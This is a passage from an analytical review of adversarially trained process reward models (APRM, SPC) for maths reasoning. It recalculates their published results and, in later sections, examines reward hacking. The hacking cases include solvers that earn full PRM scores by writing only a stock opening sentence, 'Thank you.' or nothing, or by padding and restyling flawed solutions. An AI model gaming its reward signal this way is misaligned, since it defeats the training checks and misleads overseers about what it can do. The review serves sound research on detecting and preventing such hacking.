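The Self-Play Critic (SPC), by Chen and colleagues, checks whether a solver can still reach the right answer after the generator has changed a step, rather than comparing steps with a reference. Its generator and critic both start from a Qwen model with seven billion parameters.

The generator first learns from about 13,000 pairs of right and wrong steps in PRM800K. For each pair, GPT-4 picks one of five error types and explains how to turn the right step into the wrong one. The types are logical errors, calculation errors, misunderstood conditions, incorrect rules or formulas, and incorrect approaches. These types are broad enough to include most mistakes, but the generator's examples of them all come from PRM800K.

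The critic writes a short analysis of the solution so far and of the latest step before giving its verdict. It first learns from 21,800 critiques that a reasoning model drafted and GPT-4o shortened. Chen and colleagues kept only critiques whose verdicts matched PRM800K's human labels. SPC therefore relies on existing human labels at the start but needs no new ones during the game. APRM needs only worked solutions, without step labels.

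During the game, three solvers write solutions to problems from PRM800K's training set. The generator rewrites a step from a solution with the right final answer, and the same solver then continues several times from both the original step and the new one. The new step counts as wrong, and is shown to the critic, only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step succeed and none of those from the new step do.

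| Outcome | APRM generator's reward | SPC generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, accepted | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong step, caught | 0 | −1 |
| Step doesn't count as wrong | −1 | −1 |

The difference in the middle row affects which errors give the generator a higher expected reward. Suppose an obvious error always counts as wrong and the checker accepts it 10% of the time, while a subtle error counts as wrong half the time and, when it does, the checker accepts it half the time. Under APRM, the expected reward is 0.10 for the obvious error and −0.25 for the subtle one, so the obvious error is the better choice. Under SPC, the expected rewards are −0.80 and −0.50, so the subtle error is better. Chen and colleagues weaken this effect by training the generator on equal numbers of examples from each row.

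The last row is necessary to make the generator write real errors. At first, 21.5% of its changes made a Qwen solver fail by SPC's standard, and that share rose to 33.6% after two rounds of training. When Chen and colleagues left out the examples that hadn't made the solver fail, the share fell to 12.1% after one round.

The critic's reward is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Its written analysis doesn't affect the reward, so a critic that rejects a wrong step for a bad reason gets the same +1 as one that finds the actual error.

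In its second round, SPC matches the new generator with the original critic rather than the latest one. After the first round, the new generator succeeded only 13.2% of the time against the new critic, and training on those games made the critic worse on ProcessBench. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting, and think the games were too one-sided to teach the critic anything new. Against the original critic, the new generator succeeded 32.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues then retrained the original critic on the data from both rounds.

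The second round's errors were therefore chosen to be hard for the original critic, not the improved one. APRM uses the current PRM throughout, but Juneja and colleagues don't report how often it missed the generator's errors, so their game may also have become one-sided.

### What each labelling rule lets through

SPC's rule handles valid alternatives well. A solver can continue from 5x − x² = 0 as easily as from x² − 5x = 0, so the rule wouldn't count the change as an error. SPC can also use wrong steps that look nothing like the original.

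However, like Monte Carlo labelling, the rule can label a correct but difficult step as wrong. If such a step leaves the solver with a 25% chance of success on each continuation, four continuations would all fail 32% of the time, but sixteen would all fail only 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't say how many they ran for this test. More continuations wouldn't help if the solver could never solve the problem from that step.

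SPC's rule more often makes the opposite mistake and excludes real errors. In the earlier example, one continuation in eight recovered x = 0, and that alone would keep the division by x from counting as an error. The generator would even lose a point for that step, so training discourages errors that a solver sometimes repairs.

The table applies the two published rules to invented steps. It assumes that APRM's oracle treats a clear difference in the formulas as an error, and that the wording is close enough to the gold step unless otherwise noted.

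| New step | Actually wrong? | APRM | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses all the signs in an equation | No | Probably counts as wrong | Doesn't count |
| Makes a correct substitution that the solver can't finish | No | Excluded if the wording is too different | Counts as wrong |
| Divides by x when the question asks for all solutions | Yes | Probably counts as wrong | Counts only if no continuation recovers x = 0 |
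| Divides by x when the question asks for the largest solution, 5 | Yes | Probably counts as wrong | Doesn't count if any continuation gets 5 |
| Reaches a true inequality through a theorem that doesn't apply | Yes | Probably doesn't count | Usually doesn't count |
| Uses a completely different and incorrect method | Yes | Excluded | Counts if every continuation fails |

SPC's examples of correct steps can be wrong too, because they come from solutions with the right final answer, which sometimes contain errors. If a wrong step is used as an example of a correct one, the critic earns a reward for accepting it.

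Neither rule reliably produces examples of a true conclusion with a faulty justification. In such examples, the formula that APRM's oracle checks is correct, and SPC's solver can still reach the right answer. Training under either rule therefore gives a generator little incentive to write unjustified assumptions that lead to true conclusions, although solvers often make unjustified assumptions in proofs.

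## Does adversarial training raise accuracy on unfamiliar maths?

Juneja and colleagues report that adversarial training raises accuracy on unfamiliar maths. On average, solvers guided by APRM, their adversarially trained PRM, scored 3.4 percentage points higher than solvers guided by the best conventionally trained PRM. On JEEBench, whose questions are unlike those in training, the reported lead was 5.3 points. Their own results support a smaller average lead of about 2.3 points, but all of it comes from problems outside the training set's source. SPC, the other adversarial method, clearly got better at judging steps, but its effect on solvers was mixed.

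### How APRM was compared with other methods

APRM was trained only on MATH problems. In the tests, it guided four solvers: OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, and Google's Gemma 3 models with 27 and 12 billion parameters.

The problems came from five benchmarks. MATH500 is a set of held-out MATH problems. JEEBench has maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and OlympiadBench has olympiad problems in maths and physics. The fourth benchmark has questions from the AMC, and the fifth has questions from the AIME, a harder competition for students who do well in the AMC.

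Tree of thoughts was the strongest overall of the methods that need no trained PRM. In this method, a model explores several lines of reasoning and judges them itself. ReST-MCTS, which gets its step labels from a tree search over possible solutions, was the strongest trained PRM. Juneja and colleagues gave all the methods similar amounts of compute at test time. Training took 72 GPU-hours for APRM and 60 for ReST-MCTS.

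### Recalculating the gains

The table shows APRM's accuracy minus ReST-MCTS's, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's individual scores.

| Solver | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AMC | AIME 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.2 | +1.2 | +5.1 | +3.5 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | +4.7 | +5.7 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 27B | −1.8 | +4.1 | +6.4 | +1.3 | −0.4 | +1.9 |
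| Gemma 12B | −1.4 | +2.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| **Mean** | **−0.9** | **+3.1** | **+5.2** | **+2.6** | **+1.6** | **+2.3** |

The paper appears to have swapped the labels of its AMC and AIME columns, and the table above swaps them back. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, and the AMC collection that the paper cites has 83. But the prompting methods' scores in the column labelled AIME25 are all fractions of 83, such as 75/83 = 90.4%, and their scores in the column labelled AMC are fractions of 30, such as 24/30 = 80.0%.

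The paper's averages seem to pool all the questions instead of giving each benchmark equal weight. Counting 250 questions each for MATH500 and JEEBench, 236 for OlympiadBench, 83 for the AMC and 30 for the AIME reproduces most of the printed averages and the claimed 4.2-point gain over tree of thoughts. But the gain over ReST-MCTS is then 2.4 points rather than the claimed 3.4.

The 5.3-point gain has a similar problem. Juneja and colleagues attribute it to JEEBench, but the mean gain there was only 3.1 points. On OlympiadBench, the mean gain was 5.2 points. The paper also reprints some of its draft text to show how a language model helped edit it, and in that draft OlympiadBench has the largest gains. The final version probably gives roughly the right number for the wrong benchmark.

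One of the main claims in Juneja and colleagues' paper depends on an average that is probably a misprint. They argue that conventional PRMs can stop helping as solvers get larger, because ReST-MCTS was 1.6 points better than tree of thoughts with the smaller Gemma model but 7.6 points worse with the larger one. The paper gives ReST-MCTS an average of 72.6% with the larger model, but the pooled average of the five scores is 82.6% and their simple average is 79.9%. On the pooled average, ReST-MCTS was 2.4 points better than tree of thoughts with the larger model.

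Using pooled averages throughout, the two PRMs compare with tree of thoughts as follows:

| Solver | ReST-MCTS | APRM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | +1.6 | +3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1.0 | +4.3 |
| Gemma 27B | +2.4 | +5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +2.2 | +4.3 |

APRM had the larger lead every time, but ReST-MCTS showed no sign of becoming less useful with larger solvers. The results therefore don't show that a PRM needs adversarial training to remain useful as solvers get larger.

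### The gains are on unfamiliar problems

APRM did slightly worse than ReST-MCTS on MATH500 and better on the other four benchmarks, roughly as we would expect if adversarial training improved generalisation. The smaller Gemma model scored only 81.4% on MATH500 with ReST-MCTS and did worse with APRM, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference.

All four solvers were unfamiliar to APRM, whose generator was a Llama model. MATH500 paired these solvers with familiar problems, and APRM did no better than ReST-MCTS there. It did better only when the problems were also unfamiliar.

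OlympiadBench provides the strongest evidence. APRM's mean gain there is about 12 questions out of 236, and all four solvers improved by at least 3.7 points. If the two results for a single solver were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about three points, so some of these gains could easily be luck. The consistency across solvers helps, but they answered the same questions with the same two PRMs, so they aren't four separate tests. Retraining each PRM from a different random seed would be more informative than adding a fifth solver.

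The AIME results are very weak evidence of which PRM is better, because one question is worth 3.3 points and APRM's mean gain over ReST-MCTS was half that. Prompting alone beat APRM with three of the four solvers. With a language model as the judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.0% and the larger Gemma model 73.3%, compared with 70.7% and 60.8% with APRM. With the smaller Gemma model, majority voting scored 23.3% and APRM 21.6%.

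It also isn't clear how much of the improvement is in maths, because JEEBench and OlympiadBench, where APRM gained most, both include other sciences. Gains in those sciences would, if anything, make the generalisation more impressive, but we would need a breakdown by subject to show that APRM helps with unfamiliar maths in particular.

### Science problems

Juneja and colleagues tested transfer to other subjects more directly with SciBench, a collection of college-level science and maths problems. APRM scored between 1.2 and 1.7 points higher than ReST-MCTS with each of the four solvers. It also beat tree of thoughts with three of them. With GPT-OSS-120B, for example, APRM scored 64.0% and tree of thoughts 61.4%. But with the smaller Gemma model, APRM scored 43.2% and tree of thoughts 47.6%.

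The SciBench gains for that model are strangely even. In each of the ten parts, APRM's score is between 3% and 4% higher than ReST-MCTS's in relative terms. For instance, APRM scores 10.4 against 10.0 in one part and 78.4 against 76.1 in another. Ten separate sets of questions would normally produce much more varied results, with gains in some and losses in others.

Other results have the same problem. With GPT-OSS-20B, all fifteen scores for three of the weaker trained PRMs are whole-number percentages, but some don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers. For example, 45% of 30 questions is 13.5, and 80% of 83 is 66.4. Averaging over several runs or rounding could explain some of this, but differences of one or two points between methods still deserve less trust than their decimal places suggest. Access to the individual answers would be useful.

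### Baselines and ablations

Another trained baseline was also adversarial. Juneja and colleagues adapted a method that Bukharin and colleagues had designed for outcome reward models, in which a generator searches for responses that two reward models score differently. They trained two PRMs on PRM800K from different random seeds and used a generator to produce 16 samples for each prompt. They then trained the final PRM on the samples with unusually large disagreement between the two PRMs, more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average.

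ReST-MCTS was the strongest trained baseline, so this adversarial PRM must have scored lower on average. Adversarial examples evidently don't guarantee a better PRM. But the two adversarial methods differ in the source of their labels and how long the generator keeps adapting, among other things, so we can't tell from this comparison what makes APRM better.

Training a PRM on errors from a fixed generator, with the same oracle and number of examples, could show whether the competition itself helps. Difficult examples can also be made without an opponent. Agrawal and colleagues present a later step from the same solution as if it came next. For example, the final roots of a quadratic equation may be correct but not follow from the work so far. If a PRM trained on examples like these did as well as APRM, an adaptive opponent would be unnecessary.

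The published ablations instead remove the parts of APRM that are meant to stabilise training. All of these results use GPT-OSS-20B as the solver:

| Version | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 |
| No entropy term | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 |
| No optimistic updates | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 |
| Neither | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 |
| ReST-MCTS, for comparison | 91.0 | 68.3 | 84.7 |

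If these results are reliable, the stabilisers are essential. Removing either one lowers APRM's average over the three benchmarks below that of ReST-MCTS, and removing both makes it worse than tree of thoughts on all three. Adversarial training without the stabilisers would then be worse than not training a PRM at all.

The ablation scores are suspiciously regular, though. Without the entropy term, the score on each benchmark is 95% of the full version's. Without optimistic updates it is 93%, and without both it is 92%, always to within about 0.1 points. On 250 questions, one more right answer changes the score by 0.4 points. Separate test runs seem unlikely to produce this pattern, so the ablations are weak evidence until somebody reproduces them.

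Juneja and colleagues also replaced the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the larger 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as both generator and PRM. This raised average solver accuracy by about 3.8 points, and changing the generator helped more than changing the PRM. They suggest that a larger generator writes a broader range of errors. But Llama 2 is also older and generally worse at maths, so size isn't the only difference. Being worse at maths may even make a model a better source of natural-looking mistakes.

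### Does APRM catch new types of error?

According to the ICML 2026 summary of APRM, the largest gains were on unfamiliar types of problem, "showing that it generalizes to new kinds of errors", but the gains don't show this. A solver can make a familiar arithmetic slip on an unfamiliar problem, and a PRM that catches it will raise accuracy without generalising to any new type of error. Song and colleagues also found that PRMs with very different PRMScores were almost equally good at picking solutions, so solver accuracy can reveal very little about error detection.

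The most direct evidence comes from part of PRM800K's test set, where APRM matched human labels better than the baselines on accuracy, precision, recall and F1. This is encouraging because APRM was trained without human step labels and on a different model's errors. But the problems came from MATH, and the scores combine all types of error. ProcessBench would have tested errors on harder problems, and PRMBench would have shown which types APRM detected better.

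Juneja and colleagues otherwise rely on individual examples. In the most promising one, the solver has to evaluate

F(x) = (x⁵ − 1) ÷ (x − 1) at x = 1

The solution cancels the factor x − 1, substitutes x = 1 and gets 5. ReST-MCTS accepted it, while APRM flagged the cancellation because it divides by zero. Conventional PRMs often overlook missing conditions like this. The paper calls the final answer correct, but F is undefined at x = 1, and 5 is only its limit as x approaches 1.

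Another example is meant to show that APRM can catch errors in chemistry. A solver calculates osmotic pressures from the heights of liquid columns, and the paper says that it forgot to convert centimetres to metres. But the solver's pressures are already converted. A height of 0.28 cm is 0.0028 m, which gives

980 × 9.81 × 0.0028 = 26.9 Pa

The solver got the same result. The unit of height is unclear in its formula, but the calculation is sound, so APRM's flag looks more like a false alarm than a successful transfer.

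APRM also flagged faulty steps by both GPT-OSS solvers in a problem about a gecko crossing a room. The smaller solver's work was muddled, while the larger one gave clear but wrong coordinates. At least in this case, clearer writing didn't prevent APRM from detecting the error.

The errors that APRM is known to miss are more informative. In these, a solver applies a theorem whose preconditions aren't met. They count as new errors because the generator rarely seems to have produced them. APRM's failure to catch them suggests that adversarial training helps a PRM catch errors that its generator can write and its oracle can recognise, but not necessarily others.

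### SPC's gains, round by round

Chen and colleagues measured error detection much more thoroughly, testing SPC's critic on three benchmarks. They used the same method as in their tests of PRMs on DeltaBench, so the scores below are averages of two recalls, and guessing would score 50. These scores aren't comparable with the first-error F1 scores that other papers report for ProcessBench.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
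|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 7B, prompted | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| After learning from labelled steps | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| After one adversarial round | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| After two adversarial rounds | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

Much of the critic's improvement came before adversarial training. On PRM800K, learning from human-checked critiques added 18.2 points, and the two adversarial rounds added only 4.8. The two stages added 8.0 and 6.9 points on ProcessBench, and 6.7 and 5.6 on DeltaBench. The adversarial rounds accounted for about a fifth of the total gain on PRM800K, the source of the human labels, but nearly half on the two less familiar benchmarks.

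The gains on ProcessBench extend to harder problems. The adversarial rounds added 6.2 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on MATH, 8.7 on OlympiadBench and 6.0 on Omni-MATH. These gains are better evidence of generalisation than APRM's solver accuracy, because the wrong steps in ProcessBench are real mistakes that other models made and human experts identified.

The SPC critic first learned from critiques written by a version of Qwen that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That model scored 75.2 on ProcessBench and 50.9 on DeltaBench. After two adversarial rounds, SPC scored 2.5 and 9.6 points higher, so it can't simply have been imitating that model.

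It is harder to tell how much of this improvement came from having an opponent. In the first round, the critic wrote four critiques of each generated error, and Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs in which one verdict was right and the other wrong. Without these pairs, it scored 75.0 on ProcessBench instead of 76.8. A critic trained the same way on ordinary mistakes might also have improved, and comparing the two would show what the generator contributed.

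#### Fewer errors caught on DeltaBench

DeltaBench contains long reasoning traces, whereas SPC trained on short solutions. Although its average score there rose, the critic became worse at finding errors:

| Critic | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from labelled steps | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After one adversarial round | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After two adversarial rounds | 68.2% | 52.8% |

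The whole improvement came from accepting more correct steps. This is useful in guided search, where rejecting more than half of the correct steps would waste a lot of work. It is less reassuring if the critic is used to stop bad reasoning, because it missed 47% of errors, up from 36%.

The same shift was milder on PRM800K. Over the two rounds, the share of correct steps the critic accepted rose by 7.0 points, and the share of wrong steps it flagged rose by 2.7. By the end of SPC's training, adversarial training had mostly reduced false alarms, although it might be expected to make a critic more suspicious.

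### When one opponent is too strong

In SPC's second round, whether the critic improved depended on its opponent. When Chen and colleagues added the new critic's one-sided games against the new generator to the training data, the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8 after the first round to 72.0, only slightly above its score before any adversarial training.

The score was 77.7 with the more balanced games against the original critic. Balanced games may therefore be important for avoiding damage, but they raised the first round's score by only 0.9 points.

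The result comes from a single comparison, so it doesn't establish what success rate a generator needs. The generator's success rate at deceiving the original critic rose from 20.6% to 32.5% after one round, then fell to 30.3% after the next.

*TraceForge* (2026) describes another mismatch, between a generator and a smaller critic that had to tell real reasoning traces from imitations. Within a few hundred training steps, the critic had learned shortcuts that worked well on held-out examples but gave the generator nothing useful to learn from. The team then used a critic at least as large as the generator.

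This seems to conflict with APRM's finding that a larger generator helps more than a larger PRM. But the *TraceForge* critic was detecting imitation rather than mistakes, and surface features of the text may be enough for that. Both SPC and *TraceForge* suggest checking how the two models perform against each other during training. A critic that nearly always wins may have become excellent, but it may also have found a shortcut, or its opponent may no longer provide useful training.

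### SPC's effect on solvers

Chen and colleagues also used the final critic to guide three solvers. When the critic rejected a step, the solver rewrote that step, up to five times. The table compares this method with a majority vote over five solutions, and with votes that also used either SPC or the Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K.

| Solver and test | Alone | SPC | Vote | Vote + Qwen PRM | Vote + SPC |
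|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MATH500 | 47.0 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 32B, MATH500 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 85.2 |
| R1-style 7B, MATH500 | 87.7 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B, AIME 2024 | 14.4 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| R1-style 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

SPC, an adversarially trained critic, raised every solver's accuracy on MATH500. With the two solvers that write short solutions, it did no better than the Qwen PRM used without a vote, which reached 54.6% and 82.8%. With the R1-style solver, whose long traces were unlike SPC's training data, SPC did much better than the Qwen PRM, which lowered accuracy, but a plain majority vote did just as well as SPC.

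SPC can stop a bad step before the solver builds on it, while the Qwen PRM scores finished solutions, so the comparison reflects both when each checker acts and how well it judges. A fairer test of the adversarial rounds would have run SPC's initial critic in the same search.

The results on AIME 2024 are mixed. SPC alone made the R1-style solver slightly worse, and combining it with a vote only matched the Qwen PRM. The most promising result is the larger Qwen solver's rise from 16.7% to 23.3%, but that is just two more correct answers on a 30-question exam. These are also the hardest problems in the comparison, so it remains unclear whether SPC's better error detection carries over to solving unfamiliar, difficult maths.

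### What later experiments add

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of APRM. Juneja and colleagues' project page repeats the original headline figures. Zheng's StrictPRMBench cites APRM but does not include it among the seven reward models it tests. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) uses the acronym APRM for an unrelated method, which scores a solver's internal attention patterns.

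Shihab and Afrin (2026) ran a small experiment, reported in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, with a control that APRM and SPC lack. They took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, replaced the final answer with a wrong one, and added confident but fake verification steps. When they averaged the step scores, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored the edited solution higher than the original on 8 of 54 test problems.

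After the PRM was fine-tuned on successful attacks from other problems, new attacks worked on only two to four of the 54 problems. The same amount of fine-tuning on clean solutions changed nothing, so the adversarial examples must have caused the improvement. Choosing a deliberately diverse set of attacks was no better than choosing them at random.

This shows that a PRM can learn to resist an attack on new problems, but not that it learns to recognise new types of error, because all the successful attacks used the same trick. It also doesn't show a gain in solver accuracy, because the PRM already picked a right solution every time when choosing from four, so there was no room to improve. Shihab and Afrin planned to run ProcessBench and PRMBench but hadn't done so.

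*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* reports stronger results on unfamiliar competition problems, but it uses adversarial training differently, training a solver and a critic together and then using the solver without the critic. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen solver improved from 54.0% to 61.3% on AIME 2024 and from 38.0% to 44.3% on AIME 2025, but only from 94.3% to 94.8% on MATH500. An eight-billion-parameter Llama solver gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024, 5.9 on AIME 2025 and 3.2 on MATH500.

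Each of these scores averages 30 runs, with ten random seeds for each of three training runs, so they are much less noisy than the other AIME results. The gains are relative to the solver's starting point, so they include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved. The scores also don't show how well the critic would judge another solver's work.

Adversarial games may depend heavily on answers that a program can check. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models through games between a generator and a verifier. A four-billion-parameter Gemma model gained about 10 points on logic puzzles, whose answers are easy to check. When it trained on open-ended prompts without checkable answers, it gained only 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on TabMWP, a set of maths problems with tables.

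The paper's explanation is that the verifier couldn't reliably distinguish good reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, though it acknowledges that the change of prompts could also be responsible. If the first explanation is right, adversarial training will be hardest to extend to proofs, where the errors are often faulty justifications and there may be no final answer to check.

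## Does the reward model hold up when a solver is trained against it?

When PRM scores are the only reward, solvers can learn to earn high scores without solving the problems. PRMs have been more useful as a supplement to a check on the final answer, which is how Juneja and colleagues used APRM in reinforcement learning.

### Why training is harsher than search

A search through eight solutions will rarely find a trick that appears in one solution in a thousand, but training can make that trick common.

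Reinforcement learning often penalises a solver for moving away from its starting point, as APRM does with its generator. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the ideal result gives each solution a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Suppose 30% of a solver's solutions are right and score 0.9, while 0.1% are useless but score 1.0. With β = 0.01, the value in Juneja and colleagues' experiment, this difference in score multiplies the ratio of useless to right solutions by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The useless solutions would go from 1/300 as common as the right ones to 73 times as common. Real training may stop well short, but it pushes in the same direction. A PRM's accuracy on the original solver's work is therefore weak evidence of how well it will hold up.

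### High scores with few right answers

*Reward Under Attack* reports some of the clearest failures. The solver, a general-purpose Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's score as its only reward. The training method, GRPO, has the solver write a group of solutions to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. With Qwen's seven-billion-parameter PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

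In the Qwen run, the solver ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM was arguably right to find no mistake in that sentence. It is designed to find the first error, and a solution's score was that of its worst step. Because the reward didn't require an answer, a solver could get full marks by making no mathematical claims.

The solver trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To see how much of the higher score came from style, *Reward Under Attack* reworded the solver's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which weren't in its training data, without changing the mathematics.

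| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording then lowered it by 0.169, to 0.472, so style accounts for 43% of the gain (0.169 ÷ 0.395). This figure applies only to Skywork's PRM, a limit the paper's abstract doesn't mention.

The other 57% is whatever remained after the rewording, which could be better reasoning but could also include a convincing structure or a familiar but unsuitable method. The 43% is a rough estimate, because the paper gives no score for reworded solutions from before training. Rewording might lower any solution's score a little, although the paper's earlier edits to ordinary solutions barely affected the larger Skywork PRM.

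In a separate test, text optimised to raise the scores greatly inflated those of the small Skywork PRM but not those of the Qwen PRM. A PRM can therefore resist a direct attack and still fail as a reward when a solver is trained against it.

### Was the solver simply too small?

AIME problems are very hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the low accuracy might only show that the solver was weak. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) provide evidence for and against this explanation in *VeriGate*. They trained the same solver and a larger one on easier problems, rewarding one version of each for correct final answers and another with only the product of the Qwen PRM's step scores.

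| Solver and reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, answer check | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B, PRM only | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B, answer check | 92.3 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 6.7 |
| 7B, PRM only | 92.0 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 3.3 |

The small solver scored 0% on AIME with either reward, so its accuracy there is not evidence for or against the PRM. On GSM8K's school problems, training on PRM scores gave it less than half the accuracy that training on the answer check did, so the PRM made it fail problems it could otherwise have solved.

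The larger solver performed almost equally well with either reward, with a difference of only one question on AIME. The failures in *Reward Under Attack* may be unusually severe because its solver was so small. But larger solvers can fail too, as a longer experiment with another seven-billion-parameter solver shows below.

When Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained the small solver with a PRM as its only reward, it scored 36.2% on MATH500 with Math-Shepherd's PRM and 14.2% with Qwen's, even though Qwen's is much better at finding errors. Perhaps Math-Shepherd's PRM is less likely to give high scores to empty or evasive text because it estimates the chance of reaching the right answer.

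Comparing scores from two PRMs can also reveal reward hacking. On a set of hard problems, the solver trained only on the Qwen PRM's scores averaged 0.51 from that PRM but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's, and just 1.7% of its answers were right. It had learned to write solutions that the Qwen PRM in particular scored highly. Developers could watch for this by keeping a second PRM out of training and checking whether its scores rise too.

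### APRM alongside an answer check

Juneja and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma solver on MATH problems with GRPO. The table shows its accuracy after training with different rewards, with the paper's AMC and AIME labels swapped back as before.

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AMC | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 | 53.0 | 23.3 |
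| Final answer | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 | 59.8 | 21.0 |
| Final answer and ReST-MCTS | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 61.4 | 23.3 |
| Final answer and APRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 | 65.7 | 25.3 |

On JEEBench, APRM led ReST-MCTS by 7.0 points and the final-answer reward alone by 10.4. It also led ReST-MCTS by 3.8 points on MATH500, where it had been 1.4 points behind when the two PRMs guided the same solver's search.

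The comparison with the untrained solver is less certain. The untrained solver's scores are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a majority vote over five solutions, and Juneja and colleagues don't say whether the trained solvers' scores also came from majority votes.

These results don't conflict with *Reward Under Attack*, because the solver also earned a reward for the right final answer. If it had stopped answering, it would have lost that reward.

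However, the answer check may have contributed only a small part of the total reward. Juneja and colleagues added up the PRM's probabilities for all the steps, which favours long solutions. A correct solution with eight steps, each scoring 0.95, would get 7.6 from the PRM, while a wrong one with 20 steps, each scoring 0.5, would get 10. The wrong solution would therefore get the higher total unless the answer check added more than 2.4 for a correct answer. The paper doesn't state how much the check added.

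Training apparently didn't go badly wrong, perhaps because the low learning rate and the KL penalty kept the solver close to where it started. Juneja and colleagues don't report solution lengths or how the two rewards changed during training, so we can't tell whether the solver had begun to pad its solutions.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that adding up step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is its own reward plus the rewards for all later steps. Their method, PURE, instead gives every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one that lowest score as its credit, and gives later steps zero.

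The table compares the two rules on a wrong solution from training. The PRM gave negative scores to the steps it classified as wrong. The last column uses the exact minimum rule, which PURE approximates with a smooth formula.

| Step | PRM score | Credit by summing | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
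| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards the three planning steps and penalises every attempt to carry out the plan, so the solver learns to plan without solving anything. Under the minimum rule, no part of this wrong solution earns positive credit. The solver also gains nothing by padding its solution, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

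Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summing, training collapsed at step 25, even when they also checked the final answers for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, well below where it had started. The minimum rule did much better:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
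|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Answer check on every problem | 48.3% |
| PRM only | 49.3% |
| PRM, with an answer check on 10% of problems | 53.3% |

The PRM-only score comes from the best version of the solver saved during training. By step 270, the solver was hacking the reward by writing irrelevant text such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every PRM-only run. A developer would need some problems with known answers to tell when to stop training, so even this method can't safely skip answer checks.

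The PRM accepts such text because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless fragment passes for a reasonable start even if nothing follows. The solver in *Reward Under Attack* exploited much the same loophole with its stock opening sentence.

Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable, and the combination scored 5.0 points higher than answer checks alone. Most of that lead comes from one 40-question AMC test, on which the solver got nine more questions right. The combination also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with two other Qwen solvers, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than 5.0 points.

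Answer checks don't prevent every failure either. In a run that gave the PRM's scores twice the usual weight, the solver began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues think the PRM failed to penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

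GRPO trains the solver on differences in reward within a group of solutions to the same problem. If every solution has the wrong final answer, an answer check gives them all zero, and the solver learns nothing from that problem. Before training, this happened on 45.6% of MATH problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter solver.

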